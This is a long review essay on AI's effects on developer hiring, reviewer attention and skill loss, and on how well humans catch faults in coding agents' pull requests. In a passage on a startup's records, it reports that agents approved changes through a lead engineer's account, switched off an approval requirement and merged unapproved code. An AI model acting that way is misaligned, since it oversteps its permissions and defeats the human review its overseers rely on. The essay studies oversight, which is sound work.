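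Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations on a longer-running sample of firms. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap almost unchanged, at 17.8 points. But the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies.

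The researchers tested whether over-hiring or the tax rule explained the pattern by removing computer occupations, and separately technology firms, from the data. The results barely changed, which is good evidence that neither explains the pattern across the whole economy. The test doesn't rule out either explanation for software developers, because it excluded them.

The timing is another reason to doubt that over-hiring explains everything. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic and later fell by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 or so took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

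Remote work is harder to dismiss. It may make companies less willing to hire beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, used job postings and online career profiles and found that accounting for remote work considerably weakens the link between AI and employment. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data, the same kind of adjustment reduces the gap only to 15.2 points.

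Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the largest difference. It halves the gap to about 9 points and leaves the result only weakly significant. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, which would make employers reluctant to hire them for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

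The gap may also be this large only among ADP's customers, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data but 2.2 points in a national survey, where it could have been due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them.

### Looking for repair and oversight jobs

None of these studies shows what work the remaining or newly hired staff do. Economist Sneha Puri believes that businesses still rely on developers to supervise automated coding, refine products and help clients adopt new technology, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). Her view is an interpretation of the market rather than a count of vacancies that require supervision of automated coding.

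Mentions of AI in job postings don't provide such a count either. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47% of developer postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026, and that jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the past year's increase in developer postings. But an employer may mention AI because the new developer will build an AI product or because the team uses Copilot. Neither job necessarily involves more review or repair than an ordinary developer's job.

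The clearest growth in an oversight role is in governance, risk and compliance, where staff check whether a company meets laws, contracts and security standards. These jobs rose from 9.4% of security postings in the first nine months of 2023 to 14.8% in the same months of 2026, according to CyberSN. Total security postings fell over that period, but compliance postings still rose by roughly a third, from about 25,700 to 34,900. About a quarter of them were entry-level. However, compliance staff mostly check policies and records, and new regulations could increase demand for them whether people or AI write the code.

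But vacancies for work closer to the code mostly fell. Postings in product security, which includes building security checks into software development, fell by roughly a quarter between the same periods. Postings for incident response fell by a similar share, from about 11,200 to 8,500. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, postings for application security engineers rose 9.9%, but those for penetration testers, who look for flaws by attacking a system, fell 26.6%. These single-quarter changes may just be seasonal.

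Freelance work is harder to track. If a small business pays a developer to spend a weekend fixing an AI-built application, the job never appears as an ordinary vacancy. A freelancer who advertises this kind of repair presumably expects customers, but the advertisement is only anecdotal evidence of demand. Better evidence would be the share of a freelance platform's software jobs that involve such repairs, tracked over several years.

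Contract vacancies are a rough substitute. In security, their share of postings rose from 7.8% to 9.2% between 2025 and 2026, but their number fell from about 25,000 to 21,700 because total postings fell. The debugging surveys from Undo and Lightrun don't measure hiring.

The evidence that senior developers have heavier duties therefore comes mainly from reviewers' own accounts and from company records of growing review queues. The labour data are consistent with it, since experienced workers have kept their jobs while fewer juniors have joined them. But those data don't show whether experienced developers spend their time on repair and oversight or on building new features with AI.

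### How a shift caused by debt would look

Job descriptions would be more useful than job titles. Researchers could measure how much of each developer posting concerns reviewing, maintaining or restoring software, and check whether that share grows fastest at the companies that use AI most. Time records could then show whether people do the work described in the postings. The records would need to separate repairs to recent AI-written code from repairs to older code.

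If skilled repairers were scarce and companies were competing for them, pay for maintenance and testing skills should rise faster than pay for building software. In 2025 the median tester earned 23% less than the median developer, but one year's figures don't show whether the gap is narrowing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends between more and less exposed occupations. Among software developers, pay for 22- to 25-year-olds grew somewhat faster than for older colleagues for part of the period. We would expect the opposite if companies were competing mainly for experienced reviewers. However, companies may have stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors, which would raise average pay for the younger group even if nobody's pay increased. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which can make up a large part of a senior developer's pay.

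Even a clear rise in maintenance jobs and pay could come from having more software to maintain. To isolate the effect of debt, researchers would have to compare companies that release similar amounts of software but differ in how hard their code is to change. If AI-generated debt creates jobs, the companies whose code is harder to change should hire more people to maintain it.

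## What happens to attention and skill when people supervise reliable machines?

People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to check it less and miss some of its rare failures, and experience does not reliably prevent this. Most of the evidence comes from flight simulators, medical images and reasoning puzzles rather than from software. Evidence on skill is thinner, but in one randomised trial, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the library less well afterwards than those who didn't.

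Both problems matter if experienced developers spend more of their time checking AI-written code while companies hire fewer juniors who could later replace them. But checking a reliable machine less often can be sensible, so researchers disagree about when reduced checking counts as a failure.

### The tasks that automation leaves to people

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants where computers had replaced manual control. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch for failures and take over when one occurred. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

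Even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and uses more information than a person can, operators can't check those decisions as they are made. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

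Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people learn little of it in a classroom without practice. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, so manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this.

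Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. The most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get little practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator.

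Bainbridge also pointed out that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. If agents fix a team's simple bugs, its developers are left with the difficult ones and have recently worked less with the code. *Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier research, however, and doesn't measure how many failures operators miss.

### Checking less when the machine rarely fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Participants in a flight simulation did some tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They were worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

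The results suggest that people miss failures partly because they turn their attention to other work, which is relevant to developers who review changes between their own tasks or run several agents at once. Complacency doesn't appear in every experiment, though. An earlier simulation of air traffic control found no loss of alertness or detection when a computer helped people look for conflicts between aircraft.

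The usual remedies seem weak. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People may overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, or they may act on a wrong recommendation. For example, a code reviewer could miss a security flaw because an AI review tool did not report it, or accept the tool's incorrect fix. Parasuraman and Manzey think complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

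### Missing things because they are rare

People also miss rare targets when no machine is helping them. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search artificial baggage images. When targets appeared in 1% of the images instead of 50%, the miss rate was four times as high, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe placed breast cancer images among the ordinary cases that specialists were reading in a clinic, and later showed them the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the other set.

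People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This may be the closest parallel to code review, because serious faults take many forms and a reviewer may almost never see any particular one.

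To explain these misses, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, distinguish between how well a person can tell a target from everything else and how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. When targets become rare, people can mostly still recognise them but demand more evidence, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms.

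In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

But the effect depends on the conditions. Laboratory studies with radiologists have produced mixed results. In some experiments, people get used to answering "nothing there" and respond too quickly, but they can catch these mistakes if allowed to correct their last answer. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people looked for road hazards or diseased blood cells. Rarity made them more reluctant to report a target, but only when they were told after each answer whether it was right. Being told repeatedly that there was nothing to find may have taught them not to expect a target.

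Code reviewers get a slower and less complete version of that feedback. If nothing goes wrong after they approve a change, they may conclude that it was fine, even if it contains an undiscovered fault. These experiments don't show how strongly that affects reviewers.

The effect is also hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. This method added short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In software, more false alarms would mean spending more time investigating code that works.

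### When is it right to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people work with automation, objected that missing a failure doesn't prove that a person was complacent. People have limited time, and someone who checks a reliable machine less often may be using that time well. On their view, a person is complacent only if they check less often than would be best, given how often the machine fails and how serious a failure would be.

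In a simple version of that calculation, a careful check is worth making if:

**chance of a serious fault × chance the check finds it × cost of the fault > cost of the check**

Suppose a careful review takes half an hour and catches 60% of serious faults, and each fault that gets through creates 100 hours of work. If one change in 50 contains such a fault, the review saves an average of 1.2 hours (0.02 × 0.6 × 100), more than the time it takes. If only one in 500 does, it saves about seven minutes, and the half hour is better spent on something else. The review breaks even when one change in 120 contains a serious fault.

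A reviewer who skips a check is complacent if one change in 50 is faulty but reasonable if only one in 500 is. In either case, the reviewer will look careless in hindsight if a fault gets through. The right choice also depends heavily on how much damage a fault would do. If a fault would waste 10,000 hours, the check is worthwhile even when only one change in 12,000 is faulty.

The same reasoning applies to rare targets. It often makes sense to demand more evidence before reporting something unlikely, but this is a mistake when missing a target is much worse than raising a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

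Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, went further and called the concept of complacency circular. An investigator may infer from a missed failure that the operator was complacent, and then cite complacency as the reason the operator missed it, which doesn't explain the miss.

Parasuraman and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they changed the machine's reliability and measured how detection changed. But to show complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense, researchers would also have to work out how often participants should have looked at the engines. For code reviewers, they would need to record how thoroughly people check changes before anyone knows which ones are faulty. They could then compare that effort with the fault rate and the harm a fault would cause. Reviewers with justified trust should check more when either increases, while complacent reviewers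 would check no more than before.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest signs to look for. Review time might fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Reviewers might stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Companies could also plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

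Falling review time alone doesn't show that people are paying less attention, because reviewers may have become more skilled or the agent may have improved. Planted errors are more direct evidence, but they show only whether people miss faults, not whether a closer check would have been worth the time. They also make faults more common, which may change how people search. Planted errors have a mixed record as a remedy for inattention. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test images did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

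### Following AI when it is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how readily people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, as opposed to delegating a task and still judging the result.

In three experiments by Shaw and Nave, 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Most could choose to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some questions correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer, with a short explanation, to the others.

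In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. The table shows the share of correct answers, including answers from people who had access to the chatbot but did not use it.

| Experiment | No AI | AI was right | AI was wrong | All questions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
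| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. More than half of the answers from people without AI were wrong. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

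People with access to the chatbot also got more answers right overall in the first experiment, even though it was wrong about half the time, so relying on it was reasonable if their goal was a high score. But someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes has to do well when it is wrong, and access to the chatbot made people do worse in those cases. It also made them more confident, with an average confidence of 77.0% compared with 65.3% without AI. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

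In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. This suggests that some people in the second group checked less than they could have. But even with rewards and feedback, participants followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

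In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit reduced accuracy both with and without AI. Across all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and people who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to do so.

The chatbot was wrong far more often than a current coding agent is on routine tasks. The participants also had no special expertise, no tests to run and no responsibility for what happened afterwards. The experiments are good evidence that people accept plausible wrong answers, but the rates probably don't apply to professional reviewers.

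### Skills that people lose or never learn

Someone who pays close attention can still miss a fault if they don't understand the code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from an Anthropic research programme, tested whether using AI makes it harder to gain that understanding.

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 freelance and professional programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Everyone could search the web, and half could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Shen and Tamkin asked all the programmers to work as fast as possible, then gave them a quiz on Trio to take without AI.

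The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 points is 15.4% of 27. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need when they repair AI-written code. One likely reason is that people without AI had more practice debugging. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

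Using AI did not save significant time on average, because some people spent several minutes writing questions. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found large differences in how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
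|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

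The people who had AI write the code and then asked questions about it did best, which suggests that working to understand code matters more than typing it. But there were only two of them, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better at learning to begin with.

Participants who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less about one library in about an hour, and they had less reason to learn it than if their jobs had depended on it. The trial did not test whether they would have caught up later, or whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. It therefore doesn't prove that AI makes its users slower and less intelligent, although the engineer Sean Goedecke notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating it as proof. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect than a chat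 assistant because agents require less participation, but they did not test an agent.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces can't enforce a ban on AI, so Yao linked its users to two international competitions that prohibit AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with those competitions admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead of practice. Two programmers can therefore produce equally good work with AI but differ in what they have learned. An employer would then struggle to judge from a developer's output whether they could review code well.

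Evidence that experts lose existing skills comes mainly from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which reported that endoscopists, doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera, performed worse at diagnosis without AI once they were used to working with it. The study compared doctors before and after AI was introduced rather than assigning it at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. Spotting abnormal tissue on a screen also takes different skills from working out what a program does.

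### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", a claim about both attention and skill. A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe and correct. The agent produces plans, explanations and changes faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. After many requests, people may approve them without paying attention.

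In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers relied on shortcuts when overseeing coding agents. They assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail if the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

Careless approval might also make future agents harder to oversee. If AI developers treat approval as a sign of success during training, they may reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, whether or not the work is correct. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and don't show that it has happened.

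They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. These are reasons why adapting may be harder, but they don't show that people can't do it.

Their position paper has no new data, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as essay writing, or from people's accounts of their own experience. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on overseeing AI is either theoretical or based on artificial checking tasks. Researchers have only begun to study how people oversee these systems at work.

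The evidence on skill also supports a weaker claim than theirs. Bainbridge argues that operators lose skills because they stop practising, not because they supervise. Shen and Tamkin's participants learned more when they kept asking questions about the code. Reviewers who regularly write, debug and explain code may therefore keep the skills they need, while those who only approve changes may not.

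### How code review differs from watching a control panel

Approving an agent's actions while it runs is fairly similar to working in Bainbridge's control room, because the person has to follow events as they happen and step in at the right moment. But someone reviewing a finished pull request can take as long as they need to read the code, so they can still catch a fault they missed in a moment of inattention.

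Medical screening is a better comparison in this respect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that specialists also examine images that stay visible until they choose to move on. Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. People can miss rare targets even when they have time to look again.

Serious faults are probably rare in code review too. Few of the agents' pull requests in Kraishan's sample contained even a security smell, and most smells are not serious faults. But code reviewers have to work out what the code does and compare that with what it should do, while baggage and cancer screeners search images for familiar shapes, so we can't assume that miss rates from screening apply to code review.

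Reviewers also have no fixed time limit, unlike a pilot or the operator of a failing reactor. They can leave a change until the next day or ask a colleague for help. But a long queue can still put them under time pressure, and many of the reviewers surveyed by Newman and colleagues reported this.

Tests give reviewers evidence that doesn't depend on their attention. The operators Bainbridge described often had no such evidence. A test checks the same behaviour every time, however rarely it fails. But if the agent misunderstood the task and wrote both the code and the tests, passing results may only make a reviewer more confident in the mistake.

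Finally, a team can often reverse a faulty change. Bainbridge thought that plants should shut down automatically if doing so was simple and cheap, because nobody would then have to diagnose the problem in a hurry. Restoring an earlier version of a program can also give people time to diagnose the fault, which makes lighter review reasonable for many changes. It works less well if the fault goes unnoticed for months, because later changes may depend on the faulty code. It also can't recover data that an attacker has already copied.

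## Do reviewers catch the serious faults in AI-written code, and what helps them?

Nobody seems to have measured how often human reviewers catch the serious faults in coding agents' work. In experiments where researchers planted faults in ordinary code, developers typically found about half. They did much worse on some security flaws unless told to look for security problems. That instruction has the best experimental support of any remedy.

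Evidence on how people review agents' code comes mostly from approvals and comments. In 2025, experienced reviewers came to approve agents' changes more readily, but this doesn't show that they missed more faults. Agents also gave some of the approvals recorded under a person's name.

### What reviewers caught before coding agents

Most review comments concern maintainability, such as naming and structure, rather than faults. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites classic studies that put the share at about 75%. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research, reports that only about 1% of comments address security. At Microsoft, about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford argued in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015) that reviews often miss problems serious enough to block a change.

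The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the 15% figure does not measure the share of defects that reviewers find. A reviewer who leaves 20 comments, three about defects, may have found every defect in the change. To measure that share, researchers need to know which faults the code contains, and the simplest way is to plant them.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' holidays. Most had at least three years of professional experience. Every version contained an ordinary bug that appeared only in an unusual case, plus one security flaw. The security flaw was either SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets user input change a database command, or a missing check on a quantity, which let users gain by entering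 a negative number.

A second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether instructions help reviewers. All 150 participants reviewed code with two security flaws, but only some knew the review was about security. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| Planted fault | Instructions | Reviewers | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug (2021) | General review | 146 | 52% |
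| SQL injection (2021) | General review | 80 | 65% |
| Unchecked quantity (2021) | General review | 66 | 21% |
| Sensitive data in an error message (2022) | General review | 33 | 3% |
| Sensitive data in an error message (2022) | Look for security issues | 41 | 46% |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | General review | 33 | 21% |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | Look for security issues | 41 | 61% |

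A one-sentence instruction made a large difference, but adding a security checklist had no significant further effect, even when the researchers wrote a short one for that code change.

Inattention was only part of the problem, though. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told the 80 people who had missed the security flaw that the code contained one, and only 20 of them then found it. Some of the others said they lacked the necessary knowledge, and a few had mistaken the ordinary bug for the security flaw.

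These rates may not apply to reviewers at work. The participants were volunteers who had never seen the code before, and people who know a product should recognise more of its faults. But every change in the experiments contained a fault, while serious faults are much rarer in real reviews, and people tend to miss rare things more often.

### Starting from an AI's review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI review helps people find more problems in code. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, which 29 developers then reviewed. In a third of the 72 reviews, developers worked without help. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4). In the rest, they started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as AI-written.

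Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from ChatGPT's review also ended with a median of 50%, but the review had already given them an average of 42%, so they mostly passed on what the AI had found and added little. Developers given a complete list of the problems usually reported all of them.

Developers kept most of the points ChatGPT raised and concentrated on the lines it had marked. They reported more problems than developers without help, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Even the complete list did not save time, because they still had to check each point against the code.

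Fewer than a third of the planted problems were functional defects, and today's AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4. Better AI will improve the result, but if people continue to add little to an AI's review, whatever it misses will probably still get through. In Newman and colleagues' survey of a large company, 46% of respondents said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

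Faults that depend on knowledge of a particular business may be the most likely to get past both human and AI reviewers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI models reviewed functions with one planted fault each. Claude found all five textbook faults in every run. For faults that required specialist knowledge to recognise, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. In all five runs on a function that calculates interest rates between known points, the AI reviewer raised a concern unrelated to the planted fault and declared the code correct. Similarly, Braz and colleagues' participants found the textbook flaw about three times as often as the unchecked quantity.

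Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have written their own. This should keep the AI from steering their attention, but the experiment did not test this approach.

### More approvals and fewer comments

People might also check agents' code less as they get used to it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in open-source projects.

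The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so reviewers did not necessarily spend longer reading.

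The monthly approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. In the same projects, the rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them toward approval, or they may have begun approving out of habit. The researchers favour a combination of habit and growing workload, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely.

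That argument is weak because, as Moray and Inagaki point out, people with good reason to trust a machine can sensibly check it less. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Part of the link between approvals and comments may come from how GitHub records reviews. A review can approve a change, request changes or only comment, so someone who moves from commenting to approving will probably leave fewer comments, even if they read just as carefully.

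The approval rate is also calculated per review rather than per pull request. If a reviewer comments twice on a change before approving it, one review in three is an approval, compared with one in two if the reviewer comments only once. If agents needed fewer rounds of comments to correct their code, the approval rate would therefore rise even if reviewers were as strict as before.

Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. All four agents they compared received updates during the period. To show that scrutiny had fallen too far, researchers would have to trace later faults back to the reviews that missed them.

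### Does an approval show that a person looked?

Many pull requests from AI agents have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them and found no recorded review for 61%. Another 23% had reviews only from AI, and the remaining 16% had some visible human participation.

But people also leave many human changes without a visible review. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. The researchers counted an approval without a comment as no review, so people probably looked at a larger share. The kind of participation differed, with about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests giving instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human ones.

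Human review of agents' code may have become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for pull requests written by people. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' results, but both could be right if people reviewed more of the pull requests and spent less effort on each.

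Agarwal and colleagues warn that such findings depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

Company records can be misleading in a different way. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes the records of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. Manji is its technical lead, and its engineering team has three people. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main version had to pass tests and be approved from an account other than the author's. By 16 October, 263 changes had met both conditions, not counting automatic updates to third-party components.

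For 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change also showed signs of an agent's involvement. GitHub recorded each approval as an ordinary one by the technical lead.

Manji made the decision behind some of those approvals and left the others to an agent, but kept no record of which were which. The 71 approvals therefore don't prove that nobody looked at the code.

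The other 192 changes had an engineer's approval, but that doesn't prove a person read all the code either. One of the two engineers had agents read changes, run tests and draft reviews, then checked the findings and decided what to post. This engineer reported usually reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff is the set of changed lines).

Before the rule took full effect, agents had also used Manji's account to switch off the approval requirement for administrators and merge changes without approval. Manji now recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from named people, and letting only people change the rules. These steps would show which account-holder was responsible, although a person could still approve a change without reading it.

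### How twice the changes can mean almost three times the missed faults

The number of serious faults that get past review depends on volume as well as on how well people review:

**serious faults released = changes × share seriously faulty × share missed**

The numbers in this example are invented. A company makes 1,000 changes a year, 1% of them seriously faulty, and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones. They catch six and miss four. With AI, the company makes 2,000 changes a year, and 1% are still seriously faulty, but the reviewers are busier and catch only 45% of those. They now catch nine and miss 11.

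Doubling the volume would have let eight faults through even if reviewers had kept catching the same share. They now catch a smaller share, which lets through another three. Reviewers might not notice the problem, because they are catching more serious faults than they used to.

Reviewers would have to catch 80% of the faults to keep the number missed at four. Alternatively, if they still caught 45%, the share of faulty changes would have to fall from 1% to about 0.36%. Better models could achieve that, so a lower catch rate doesn't always mean more serious faults reach users.

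### What reviewers have to work with

Many reviewers have too little time. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 41% felt pressure to go faster at least that often. At Bashi AI, one engineer approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes. Each approval came with a written review, but the records can't show how closely the engineer had checked the code.

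Reviewers also need information that the changed lines don't contain. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, an earlier study at Microsoft, found that understanding the code and the change is the key to reviewing. Both engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something else, such as real data or extreme values. One of them ran a new test five times after it had passed in the automatic checks, and it failed three times, which someone who only read the code could easily have missed.

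Professional experience may matter less than recent practice in helping reviewers catch serious faults. In Braz and colleagues' 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the security flaw, as were those who thought about security when writing code. Years of professional experience made no significant difference.

Reviewers seem to have more power to stop an agent's change than a colleague's, at least in some open-source projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all from Devin, with 953 human ones in five projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Of the pull requests without such approval, projects merged only 12% of the agents' but 61% of the human ones, usually because the human authors merged their own work.

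That power is weaker when a reviewer approves a change with a condition. The engineer who had caught the unreliable test approved two other changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. It would have been safer for the engineer to formally request changes.

Reviewers probably lack feedback on missed faults more than anything else. Unless someone traces later faults back to the reviews that missed them, reviewers can't tell whether they catch 60% of faults or 45%. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, along with data on later defects. This could help reviewers judge how much to trust an agent, but it could also make them overly cautious if managers use it to assign blame.

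### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers which of 14 strategies had helped most with the burden of review, and let each person choose two. The table gives some of the results.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review a change before submitting it, with or without AI | 41% | 27% |
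| Explain the author's intent or decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have managers encourage review | 27% | 16% |
| Accept only changes that are ready for review | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Decide more systematically which changes to review first | 17% | 8% |

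These answers are opinions, and the survey did not measure how many faults people caught. A strategy can make review less tiring without making it more effective.

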